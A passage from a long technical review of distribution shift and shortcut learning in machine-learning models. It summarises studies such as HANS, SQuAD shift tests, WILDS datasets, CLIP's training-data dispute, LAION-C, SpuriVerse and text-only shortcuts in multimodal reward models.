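| Unusual road layouts | −5% | +8% to +37% | −5% |

The naive predictor doesn't use background road users as input, yet its error rose by 12% in scenes without them, so those scenes must be harder for some other reason. Only the rest of the full models' increase in error could come from relying on irrelevant road users. On unusual road layouts, the naive predictor improved, probably because many of the held-out roads were long and straight. The full models still got worse, which suggests that they had learned something about maps or traffic that didn't carry over to those roads. This is consistent with a shortcut, but the split alone doesn't identify which one.

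The choice of measure also matters. Of the three deliberate shifts, the shift to scenes with high safety relevance caused the smallest average rise in position error, but it was the only one that increased collisions.

The safety split is unrealistic by the reasoning Koh and colleagues apply to pedestrian detectors trained only on daytime images, because no developer would leave the most dangerous scenes out of the training data. It makes more sense as a stand-in for scenes more dangerous than any in the archive.

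### Missing records and too few domains

Researchers can split data only by characteristics that are recorded or can be computed. The driving data generally lack the time of day and the weather, so *ControlledShifts* could not test those. *FAD-YOLO*, a 2026 system that distinguishes two early forms of lung cancer on CT scans, was trained on images from one center and tested on 300 images from elsewhere. The outside images had no record of scanner model or slice thickness, so its developers could not compare cases with matching equipment.

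A recorded domain can also hide smaller ones. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency-department X-rays with 100% accuracy. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and 41.1% of the inpatient X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of the emergency ones. A model could therefore use the department as a shortcut even if it were trained and used in a single hospital. The researchers noticed the differences only when they looked through the images by hand, and splitting the data by hospital alone would not have revealed them.

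The number of held-out domains matters as much as the number of images. Camelyon17's test set has 85,054 patches, but they come from ten slides at one hospital, the fifth in the dataset. The same models scored 84.9% at the fourth hospital, which supplied the validation data, and about 15 points less at the fifth. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth because its patches looked the most distinctive, and they tuned the models on the fourth, so neither score estimates how a model would do at a typical new hospital. Accuracy at the fifth hospital also had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across ten training runs that differed only in their random seed.

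With data from five hospitals, researchers can train five times and hold out a different hospital each time. This gives a rough idea of how much performance varies between hospitals, though five Dutch hospitals can't represent hospitals everywhere. Even dozens of domains may be too few if they vary a lot. Koh and colleagues assigned the iWildCam cameras to the validation and test sets at random, yet the model's accuracy was 62.7% on the 32 validation cameras and 71.6% on the 48 test cameras. Macro F1 was instead higher on the validation cameras (37.4) than on the test cameras (31.0), partly because the two sets contained different species and different shares of empty pictures.

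## Natural variation in language

A product review has an author, a date and a product category, and a comment on a news site belongs to an article, so researchers can hold out authors, years or topics for testing. Text also varies by source (an encyclopedia or a web forum), by dialect and by language. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed more than 400 papers that test language models on unfamiliar data. They note that "domain" has no precise definition for text. Some researchers use it to mean a genre, such as fiction, letters or phone calls, while others use it to mean a subject, such as biomedicine, or a community of speakers.

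Changes in topic, language and time cause different problems. A change of topic can reverse the meaning of a phrase. Hupkes and colleagues point out that "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. A change of language can alter word order. After training on labeled English data, a multilingual version of BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, worked well in languages with other scripts, but it had systematic trouble between languages that order words differently, such as English and Japanese. Over time, new products and names appear that are not in the training data.

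### What "natural" means for text

Taori and colleagues called a shift between image datasets natural if both datasets contained only unmodified images. That definition is less helpful for text. For many language tasks, people have to write the test questions because they can't find existing ones. The definition also doesn't exclude sentences that a program assembles from a template, since these aren't modified versions of older sentences.

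A more useful question is why someone wrote the text. People write product reviews for other shoppers. Paid workers write questions because researchers ask for them, and some researchers ask for questions that a model will get wrong. A single test can combine text written for different reasons, such as a newspaper passage and a question that a worker was paid to write about it.

The writer's purpose matters because people paid to write examples have habits that models can use as shortcuts. Honda and colleagues trace many shortcuts in language datasets to the simple rules and preferences of the people who wrote and labeled the examples. In natural language inference, the task is to decide whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). Workers who need a hypothesis that contradicts the premise often add a negation, so models can guess many labels from the hypothesis alone.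 New workers who write a test under the same instructions will probably have the same habits, and the shortcut will still work.

### Reading comprehension on four kinds of text

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), from 2016, consists of Wikipedia passages and questions whose answers are a few words from the passage. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built four new test sets for it. They took passages from Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, and matched passage lengths to SQuAD's. Mechanical Turk workers then wrote and answered questions, with SQuAD's instructions and screen layout and with pay adjusted for inflation. Each set has roughly 8,000 to 10,000 questions.

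The score is F1, as for the camera traps, but it is computed on words so that partly correct answers earn credit. Precision P is the share of words in the model's answer that belong to the reference answer, and recall R is the share of words in the reference answer that the model gave. In one newspaper passage, a man remembers that his family could almost fill a baseball team, and the question asks for the sport. If a model answered "full baseball team" instead of "baseball", P would be 1/3, R would be 1, and F1 would be 50%.

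Miller and colleagues tested more than 100 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard. The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set. The table shows how many points the models and the researchers lost compared with their scores on SQuAD.

| Source of the new passages | Average model | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
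| Reddit | 14.0 | 11.5 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 11.9 | 3.0 |

The small loss on new Wikipedia passages makes it unlikely that the models had merely adapted to the old test questions. It also shows that the new question-writing procedure was close to the old one. Human scores were at most 0.3 points lower on Reddit and Amazon than on new Wikipedia passages, while the average model's score was about 12 points lower on Reddit and 16 lower on Amazon. The top model, XLNet, matched the human score of 95.1 on SQuAD, but on Amazon it scored 81.7 and people scored 92.1.

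The human scores show that people could find the answers to the new questions. Ordinary readers might score differently, because the people tested were graduate students and postdocs who had each practiced on 500 SQuAD questions and checked their answers.

As with image classifiers, scores on the new tests rose nearly linearly with scores on SQuAD. Each extra point on SQuAD corresponded to 1.19 more points on Reddit and 1.36 more on Amazon, so models that did better on SQuAD lost fewer points on those two tests.

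Miller and colleagues then looked for the cause of the losses. Perhaps Amazon reviews simply led to more questions of a difficult type. To check this, they sorted the questions into types and calculated the score that a model would get if only the mix of types had changed:

predicted F1 = Σ s_t · F_t,

where F_t is the model's F1 on SQuAD questions of type t, and s_t is the share of that type in the new test. They did this for the type of answer (such as a number or a name), for how differently the question and the answer sentence were built, and for the reasoning required. The mixes did differ. In samples of 192 questions, 8.3% of SQuAD's questions required knowledge of the world to match different wordings, compared with 20.3% of Reddit's and 18.8% of Amazon's. But the first two classifications explained only a small part of the losses, and the third explained almost none. Models did worse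 on Reddit and Amazon even on questions of the same type.

The cause therefore remains unknown. The models may have relied on features of encyclopedia prose, which would be a shortcut, or they may have been trained on too little slang and too few loosely structured sentences. The test also can't expose shortcuts based on question writers' habits, because the question-writing procedure stayed the same.

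XLNet failed in an unusual way on the newspaper passages, and its scores do little to explain why. It lost nearly 10 points of F1 and 40 points of exact match, which counts only answers identical to a reference answer. Many of its answers must have overlapped with the right one without matching it. Standardizing the punctuation characters didn't fix the problem, and a close variant of XLNet didn't have it.

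Training on more kinds of questions helped some models. The best of a group trained on six question-answering datasets beat every SQuAD model on Reddit and Amazon. Many others in the group gained little or nothing, and all scored well below humans.

### A test built around three shortcuts

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, started with a suspicion that inference models followed three particular rules, or heuristics. They then wrote a test, called HANS, on which those rules would fail.

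The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor", because the actor paid the doctor. But every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, so a model that checks only for shared words will classify the hypothesis as implied.

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs in several genres, and tested them on HANS. The table gives BERT's accuracy for each heuristic, first on pairs where the heuristic gives the right answer and then on pairs where it doesn't.

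| Heuristic | What it assumes | Pair on which it fails | Heuristic right | Heuristic wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A sentence implies anything built from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | A sentence implies any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
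| Constituent | A sentence implies any complete phrase or clause in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test and averaged about 55% across the six HANS scores. Although that average is close to the 50% expected from guessing, the separate scores show that BERT answered "implies" almost every time, as the heuristics predict. A model that guessed would get about half of each kind right.

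BERT did not follow the rule perfectly, because it had picked up some exceptions. It got 39% right when the premise joined two people with "and", but 0% when the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object ("The judge called the lawyer" / "The lawyer called the judge").

MNLI's training set contains 2,158 pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it, so training on it did little to discourage the heuristic. In 133 of those 261 pairs, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could classify them correctly with a second shortcut based on negation. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the imbalance comes from the way paid workers write such pairs, since it appears even in a dataset with many genres.

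To check whether the models could do the task, the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI's 392,702 training pairs. BERT then got nearly all of HANS right, and its MNLI score hardly changed. But when the researchers left some sentence types out of the added pairs, the results were mixed. After seeing many passive sentences that did not imply the hypothesis, BERT got 0% on passive sentences that did, probably because it had replaced one shortcut with another.

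HANS is also harder for people than MNLI. Three linguists averaged 97%, while Mechanical Turk workers averaged 76% after the researchers excluded more than half of them for failing simple control questions. But the workers did about equally well on both kinds of pairs (75% and 77%), so they were probably not following the heuristics.

### Choosing between designed and natural tests

HANS can identify a shortcut because it tests for specific shortcuts chosen in advance, but it provides much less evidence about how often the shortcut does harm. The 261 pairs that contradict the shortcut make up about one in 1,500 of MNLI's training pairs, so a random test set of 10,000 pairs would contain about seven. A model that got all seven wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point in accuracy. That frequency applies to sentences that workers wrote for MNLI, and it could be very different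 in other uses. For example, a program that checks contracts to see who owes money to whom would encounter such pairs very often.

The Amazon questions, by contrast, use passages sampled from real reviews of home and kitchen products, so a 17-point loss there is a fair warning to anyone who wants to use a SQuAD model on such reviews. But a developer can't tell from the loss what to fix. One practical approach is to start with natural text, read the failures, guess at a rule that would produce them, and then design a test of that rule.

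Two other methods fall between these extremes. To build contrast sets, people make small edits to real test examples that usually change the right answer, such as turning a favorable review into an unfavorable one. The edits change the part that should decide the answer but keep most of the natural text. CheckList helps developers write many small tests of particular abilities, such as understanding negation, often from templates. Both methods depend on the test writer's idea of what might go wrong.

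A designed test can also lead developers to choose the wrong fix. Shortcuts help on data like the training data, so removing them tends to lower accuracy there. Honda and colleagues warn that extreme shifts don't always occur once a model is in use, and a developer who optimizes for HANS alone may lose accuracy on common sentences to gain it on rare ones. They also note that many methods for removing shortcuts need test or validation data with the same shift to choose their settings, but a developer who doesn't know which shift to expect won't have that data.

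A model can score well on one designed test and still rely on other shortcuts. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) list textual cues, including negation words, overlapping words, position and style. They also trained models on images in which backgrounds, watermarks or both could serve as shortcuts. The models relied heavily on backgrounds and weakly on watermarks. When both cues were present, accuracy on shifted images was usually between the accuracies for each cue alone. Zhao and colleagues infer that a remedy may remove a weak shortcut but leave a strong one.

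### The people a text mentions

CivilComments, one of the datasets that Koh and colleagues adapted for WILDS, contains 450,000 comments on online articles. At least ten people rated each comment as toxic or not. The test measures whether a filter does equally well on comments that mention different groups of people, whoever wrote them. It covers eight groups, such as women and Muslims, and separates the toxic and harmless comments that mention each, which makes 16 groups of comments.

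With standard training, average accuracy was 92.2% and worst-group accuracy was 56.0%. As an example of poor performance, Koh and colleagues single out toxic comments about smaller religions, of which the filter caught only 57.4%. Toxic comments are a minority of the data, so a filter can miss many of them and still have high average accuracy. When the researchers gave toxic and harmless comments equal weight in training, worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2%, while average accuracy fell only to 89.8%. This narrowed the gap from about 36 points to about 21 without using any information about who was mentioned.

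Signs of a shortcut are clearer in a model trained to balance its errors on toxic and harmless comments. The first column of figures below comes from the number of comments of each kind in the test set.

| People mentioned | Share of comments that are toxic | Accuracy on harmless comments | Accuracy on toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christians | 9% | 92.6% | 69.2% |
| Women | 14% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
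| Other religions | 15% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Men | 15% | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| Muslims | 23% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| LGBTQ people | 27% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| White people | 28% | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| Black people | 32% | 72.2% | 79.6% |

The model flags harmless comments about a group more often when a larger share of the comments about that group are toxic. It also catches a larger share of the toxic comments about Black and White people than of those about Christians. This suggests that a mention of race makes the model more likely to predict "toxic", because if comments about race were only harder to judge, accuracy should be lower on both toxic and harmless comments. Hupkes and colleagues cite a similar case in which classifiers rated "I am a gay man" as highly toxic because the word "gay" often appears in toxic comments.

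Harmless comments about race may also be angrier on average than harmless comments about Christians, so the table can't show whether the group named or the anger raises the score. A researcher could test this by changing only the group named in a comment. If the score rose, the comment's anger could not be the reason.

### The people who write it

In the Amazon dataset from WILDS, a model predicts a review's star rating from its text, and the test reviews come from people who wrote none of the training reviews. Koh and colleagues compute the model's accuracy for each reviewer separately and report the 10th percentile, the accuracy that the model fails to reach for one reviewer in ten. That figure was 53.8%, compared with an average accuracy of 71.9%.

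This 18-point gap mostly reflects differences between reviewers, rather than the effect of moving to new ones. Koh and colleagues found similar disparities whether or not the model had trained on the same people, so a model can perform poorly for some users even if it has seen their earlier writing.

Chance explains part of the gap. If the model's true accuracy were 72% for everyone and each person had 75 reviews, some people would still have more difficult reviews than others, and the 10th percentile of accuracy across people would be about 65%. Chance alone would produce the whole gap only if each person had about ten reviews.

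People also use star ratings differently. One reviewer in the dataset gave five stars to shoes whose color "fades very quickly", and another gave four to a product that worked well but tilted forward a little. If two reviewers would attach different ratings to the same text, the relation between text and label differs between them, which is a concept shift. A model given only the text can't predict both ratings correctly, so low accuracy for some reviewers doesn't necessarily mean that the model relies on a shortcut.

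### Dialect

Dialect varies with the author too, but it follows regular rules of grammar. In African American English, for example, a speaker may say "She at work" where standard American English has "She is at work". Koh and colleagues list earlier studies in which language software did worse on this dialect at tasks including labeling parts of speech, parsing sentences, identifying a text's language, and correcting typing errors. Commercial speech recognition also made more errors for Black speakers than for White ones. All of these studies date from 2021 or earlier, before current language models, so they show that dialect can affect performance but not how large the effect is now.

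Messages by speakers of two dialects may differ in topic, length and spelling as well as dialect, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of dialect. A cleaner test uses pairs of texts, one in each dialect, with the same meaning and the same right answer. Native speakers can write the second version, or a program can apply rules such as dropping "is". A program is cheaper and changes exactly one feature at a time, but it may produce sentences that no speaker would use.

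Even with such pairs, a difference in results doesn't always indicate a shortcut. If a model answers fewer arithmetic questions correctly in one dialect, it may just be unfamiliar with the grammar. But a filter that rates the same harmless remark as more toxic in one dialect is using the dialect as evidence of toxicity. It could have learned this shortcut from training data that contained more toxic comments in that dialect.

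### Classifying and selecting shifts

Language varies in so many ways that two studies of generalization can test quite different things. The GenBench taxonomy, by Hupkes and colleagues, classifies a study by five properties: why the researchers did it, what kind of generalization they tested, which distributions changed, where the change came from, and at which stage of training or testing it occurred.

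The fourth property is the closest to the question of naturalness. It depends on how much the researchers control.

| Source of the shift | What the researchers control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Naturally occurring | Neither the texts nor how they divide | Training on Wikipedia, testing on Reddit |
| Split of a natural collection | How the texts divide | Training on short sentences, testing on long ones |
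| Generated | The texts on one side, usually the test | Training on MNLI, testing on HANS |
| Fully generated | The texts and how they divide | Artificial sentences on both sides |

Researchers have more control over the tests lower in the table, so they can better identify what caused a failure. The boundaries between the categories are not sharp. In the Reddit test by Miller and colleagues, for example, the passages occurred naturally, but workers wrote the questions for the test.

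For the third property, GenBench uses "covariate shift" in the usual sense and counts HANS as an example, because the rules of inference stay the same while the sentences change. However, it uses "label shift" to mean a change in P(Y|X), which earlier sections call concept shift. A "full shift" changes both P(X) and P(Y|X).

In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that the shifts in earlier studies were often too easy to measure robustness well. Their benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks with 20 datasets. For each task, a model trains on one large and varied dataset, such as SQuAD for question answering, and is tested on three others. The researchers chose those three based on how much each candidate's text differed in meaning from the training data and how much performance fell on it. The first criterion excludes near-duplicates of the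 training set, and the second excludes shifts that models already handle.

Because of the second criterion, BOSS, like WILDS, can't show how often a change of dataset harms performance. Its shifts are also not all natural. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes benchmarks of this type as tests of natural, real-world shifts, but notes that one of BOSS's sentiment datasets, Dynasent, contains examples made to mislead models.

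Miller and colleagues point out that datasets built by different teams differ in their instructions, workers and kinds of questions as well as in their text. Human F1 scores differ by 10 points between SQuAD and NewsQA, a question-answering dataset based on news articles. A drop in a model's score from one to the other would partly reflect that difference, so the human score on each dataset is worth reporting beside the model's.

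### Variation in prompts

A large language model receives its task in a prompt that the user types, so the wording of the request varies as well as the text to be processed. Two people who want the same review classified may phrase the request differently, misspell words, or put the review before or after the instruction.

Adding the domain to the prompt also turns some concept shifts into covariate shifts, as Hupkes and colleagues explain. For example, the sentiment of "It doesn't run" depends on the product, so it becomes clear once the prompt says that the product is mascara.

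Prompting a model instead of fine-tuning it may also protect it from some shortcuts. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues compared over 350 models on 16 datasets. In many cases, a model's score on familiar data predicted its score on shifted data, regardless of its design. But models that answered from instructions alone, or from a few examples in the prompt, were more robust than models fully fine-tuned on a question-answering dataset. One plausible reason is that a model can't learn the habits of a dataset's writers from that dataset if it hasn't trained on it. The examples in a prompt can still introduce a spurious correlation, such as one between length and label when all the favorable reviews are long and all the unfavorable ones are short.

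A researcher could test for this by changing only the lengths of the examples. To test the effect of wording, the researcher could ask many users to write their own request for the same task, then run every request on the same reviews. Differences in average accuracy beyond the model's random variation would then come from the requests. Someone would have to check that the requests ask for the same thing, because "Is this review positive?" and "Would this person buy it again?" can have different right answers.

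Such a test can show that a model is sensitive to wording, but not that the wording is new to it. Developers often keep the training text private, and Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for studies that assume, without checking, that the training and test data differ.

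## Models trained on most of the web

Whether a test is out of distribution depends on what the model trained on. ImageNet's 1.3 million training pictures are public, so a researcher can confirm that few of them are drawings before using drawings as a test. LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned pictures from the web, has about 300 times as many pictures, too many for people to look through. OpenAI trained its image model CLIP on 400 million pictures that it has kept private, so outsiders can't check them. If a model trained on either collection does well on drawings of dogs, it may have learned what a dog looks like in any style, or it may have trained on a lot of drawn dogs.

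### The dispute over CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learns from pictures and the text that accompanied them on the web, rather than from class labels. Training moves the network's numerical representation of each picture closer to that of its own text and further from those of other texts. To classify a new picture, the user supplies a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the phrase whose representation is closest to the picture's.

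CLIP held up better than earlier models under distribution shifts on which years of work on robust training had made little progress. Most ImageNet models lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, but CLIP lost about 6, and it also lost less on many other shifted tests. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of this robustness: the number of training pictures, their source, the use of text in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and the training objective that matches pictures with text.

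Earlier studies had ruled out the number of pictures as the explanation for CLIP's robustness, because training on a random part of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but leaves its effective robustness the same. To test the effect of text, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They trained some models to match these pictures with their text and others to predict their class labels. At the same standard accuracy, both kinds of model had roughly the same accuracy on shifted data, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness.

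They also tried the reverse, removing most of the text from a collection that does make CLIP-style models more robust, 15 million captioned pictures from YFCC. They started with a network trained on the pictures alone, then taught it ImageNet's classes using only the pictures whose captions named exactly one class, about 11% of the total. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a model trained on all the pictures and captions.

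Changing the phrases used at test time affected effective robustness no more than mixing in random guesses would. Related training objectives brought little or no robustness when the training images came from ImageNet. The remaining possible explanation for the robustness was the source of the training images.

Fang and colleagues credit the greater diversity of the web pictures, but their experiments don't isolate diversity from other differences between the sources. Shi and colleagues showed that the apparent advantage of YFCC models also depends on using ImageNet as the standard test.

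Another explanation is that the web already contains the test pictures, or very similar ones. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, examined this using LAION because anyone can search it. LAION contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white sketches, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of 0.04% of them.

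They measured the similarity s of two pictures on a scale from −1 to 1, using a CLIP model's representations. For a test picture t and a training set D, the similarity of the closest match is

s(t, D) = max s(t, x) over all x in D.

CLIP classified 35% of sketches correctly when the closest match had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% when the similarity was close to 1. This doesn't prove that the matches helped, because a typical sketch of a common object is both easier to recognize and more likely to have a close match.

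Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore retrained CLIP after deleting, for each test picture t, every LAION picture x with s(t, x) > s(t, ImageNet), so that LAION no longer had closer matches than ImageNet did. Accuracy on the corresponding tests fell only slightly, so near-copies of the test pictures could not explain most of CLIP's performance.

### Training on photographs alone

Deleting the closest matches to a test sketch still leaves many other sketches that can teach a model what sketches look like. In a follow-up paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, the same five researchers and two others (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that at least 6.4% of the 187 million pictures left after the earlier deletions were renditions, such as drawings, paintings and graphics, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set.

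To remove renditions altogether, the researchers first labeled 19,000 random LAION pictures by hand. They labeled a picture natural if it kept fine texture and a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. Collages, pictures of text and other unclear cases went into a third group. They trained domain classifiers on 13,000 of these pictures, then set each classifier's threshold so that 98% of the pictures it accepted in a separate sample belonged to the intended group.

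They applied the classifiers to a deduplicated version of LAION with 200 million pictures. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million pictures, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. The thresholds were so strict that nearly two-thirds of the pictures went into neither set. The researchers also cleaned the test sets, several of which contained many pictures of the wrong kind.

They then trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of 57 million pictures. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests.

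| Training pictures | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained on the random sample, although they were slightly more accurate on natural images. The ratio stayed about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to hold for larger ones too. The true effect may be somewhat greater, because LAION-Natural probably still contains some renditions. In another sample, only 95% of the pictures accepted as natural were natural.

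The result separates coverage from generalization. A model has coverage of a condition if its training data included similar examples, and it generalizes if it performs well without them. Most of CLIP's success with renditions came from coverage, but the model trained on natural images generalized to some extent, since it scored well above chance on renditions. Models trained on more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy.

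Training data that covers drawings is good enough for someone who wants to sort drawings, whether or not the model generalizes. The difference between coverage and generalization matters to someone who takes a high score on drawings as a sign that the model will also handle conditions missing from its training data, and to someone looking for shortcuts. Suppose a model trained on photographs recognizes animals by the texture of their fur. Adding drawings might teach it to use shape for everything or teach it a second set of cues that work only for drawings, and accuracy on drawings would rise in both cases.

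The 2024 study settles only part of the dispute over CLIP. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which consist of photographs, the model trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness as models trained on the full mixture, so renditions don't explain CLIP's gains on those tests. One possible explanation is that web photographs show more unusual viewpoints and settings than ImageNet does, but nobody in this dispute tested it by removing such photographs, for example those of overturned chairs, from the training data.

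### Distortions designed to be new

The synthetic corruptions in ImageNet-C have the same problem as drawings, because blurry and heavily compressed pictures are common on the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six distortions that they thought were unlikely to appear there. They applied each at five strengths to ImageNet pictures in 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. A good result on these pictures is harder to explain by similar pictures in the training data, but the test is less realistic, because users are unlikely to submit photographs cut into bent vertical lines.

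Li and colleagues give several kinds of evidence that the distortions are new. They easily found web pictures resembling those in ImageNet-C by searching for the names of its corruptions. On a measure of the distance between two collections of images, LAION-C was about 70 from LAION, and ImageNet-C was about 40 from it. Models also did worse on LAION-C, but this is weak evidence of novelty. The researchers had tuned the strongest level of each distortion until either people or a standard model could only guess, and even a familiar distortion would be difficult if it hid enough of the picture.

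To check that the pictures remained recognizable, they took a large model pretrained on 2 billion web pictures and trained it further on distorted ones, which raised its accuracy on all six distortions. They also showed distorted pictures to 19 people, who had 2.5 seconds to look at each and 2 seconds to choose a class. The last column compares the best person with the best model.

| Distortion | Change to the picture | Accuracy before further training | Accuracy after | Best person and best model |
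|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Tiles replaced by other pictures of similar color | 45.2% | 80.6% | Similar |
| Vertical lines | Picture redrawn as bent line segments | 51.2% | 93.6% | Similar, but person ahead at the strongest level |
| Glitched | Strips and color channels shifted | 69.8% | 96.8% | Similar |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightness altered in alternating squares | 88.2% | 97.8% | Model ahead |
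| Geometric shapes | Overlapping shapes drawn on top | 64.4% | 89.8% | Model ahead |
| Stickers | Patches of other pictures pasted on top | 24.6% | 67.4% | Model ahead |

A few years earlier, people had done far better than models on distorted pictures. The change is striking, even though the comparison slightly favors the models because the best result comes from 58 models and only 19 people.

Better accuracy did not mean that the models used the same features as people. Li and colleagues compared the mistakes of people and models using error consistency, which is 1 when two observers get exactly the same pictures wrong and 0 when their mistakes overlap only as much as chance predicts. Between people and models, it ranged from 0 to 0.4. The researchers think the models probably use the background, among other cues. If so, a model can beat people under a new distortion by relying on a feature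 its designers did not intend. For example, a sticker over a boat may leave the water visible.

### New questions and old mistakes

The simplest protection against test items leaking into a language model's training data is to write new ones. GSM1k, from 2024, is a set of grade-school arithmetic problems written to match GSM8K, an older test that had circulated online for years. ImageNetV2 took a similar approach. Some families of models did clearly worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorized the old ones, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both. Equal scores rule out an advantage from memorizing particular problems, but they don't show that a model can handle an unfamiliar kind of problem, because the new problems closely resemble the old ones.

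Other researchers start from the mistakes that models make and look for spurious cues behind them. CounterAnimal, also from 2024, contrasts photographs of animals on backgrounds where CLIP does well with photographs of the same animals on backgrounds where it does worse, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. The makers of *SpuriVerse* looked for many more kinds of cue. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, began with 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures, of which OpenAI's GPT-4o got 11,225 wrong. They reduced these in several steps:

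1. GPT-4o judged whether a spurious cue could explain each mistake and named the likely cue. This left 1,717 questions.
2. People checked these judgments, corrected the cues where necessary, and kept 194 questions.
3. GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene for each question. The right answer was the same in both, but only one included the cue. If the question was about the weather, for example, both scenes might be sunny, with an open umbrella in just one.
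4. An image generator made ten pictures from each description, and people checked them.
5. The researchers kept a question if at least one of three models scored at least 30 percentage points lower on the pictures with the cue.

This left 124 questions, each with its original picture and ten generated pictures that contain the cue. Comparing pictures with and without the cue is a much better test than asking a model to explain its own mistake. But with only ten pictures of each kind, chance can produce a 30-point difference. If a model's true accuracy were 50% with or without the cue, a question would pass the last step about 13% of the time with one model, and about 35% of the time with at least one of three independent models. About 67 of the 194 questions would then pass by chance, far fewer than the 124 that did. Most of the cues therefore probably have a real effect, but some may not.

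None of the 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested beat random guessing, which would score 40.7%, on the original pictures. The best two, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scored 37.9%. On random questions from the same sources, all 15 models scored between 64% and 85%. Scores below chance would be expected if the cue draws a model toward a particular wrong answer. GPT-4o's 15.3% is less informative because the researchers had selected the questions from its mistakes. On the generated pictures, which were simpler, OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest, at 51.5%. All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current ones.

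Yang and colleagues then trained two models on some of the cues and tested them on others. After training on generated pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 35.2% to 78.4% on original pictures with cues it had not trained on, but fell from 81.2% to 67.2% on ordinary questions. The researchers suggest that models need shortcuts to answer some ordinary questions correctly. The model may instead have learned a new shortcut. The most obvious answer was wrong in every training example, so avoiding it would work well on the held-out cues and badly on ordinary questions. Adding ordinary questions to the training data made both changes smaller, with scores of 64.8% on the held-out cues and 74.5% on ordinary questions. This result fits either explanation.

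### Judging answers without looking at the picture

Even if nobody knows everything a model saw on the web, researchers who train it further know what data they added. They can train it on one dataset, test it on another, and measure the effect of the added training. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) did this with multimodal reward models in *The Devil Is in the Details*. A reward model scores answers as a stand-in for human judgment, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. The models in this study received a picture, a question and two answers, and had to score the better answer higher.

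The researchers used three datasets, VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V, all of which favor helpful answers that are faithful to the picture. Models averaged 91.4% accuracy on new examples from the dataset they had trained on and 68.1% on the other two. The model trained on POVID scored 100% on POVID's own test but 47.8% on one of the others, where guessing would give 50%.

Li and colleagues suspected that the text alone gave away the better answer, so they removed the pictures.

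| Pictures available | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training and testing | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| In training only | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| In neither | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

Models did almost as well without the pictures, though the task was to judge whether answers fitted them. In POVID, the worse answers were made by inserting false details into good ones. These additions often had nothing to do with the question, so a model could learn to mark down irrelevant descriptions without checking whether they were true. Length was another possible clue, but text-only models still did very well when the better answers were longer exactly as often as they were shorter.

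High accuracy without pictures shows that the shortcut was available. To find out whether it also caused the failures on other datasets, the researchers trained a text-only model and a full model on the same data. They then divided another dataset's test examples by whether the text-only model got them right. The full model was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the examples that the text-only model got wrong, with differences between 14.2 and 57.5 points.

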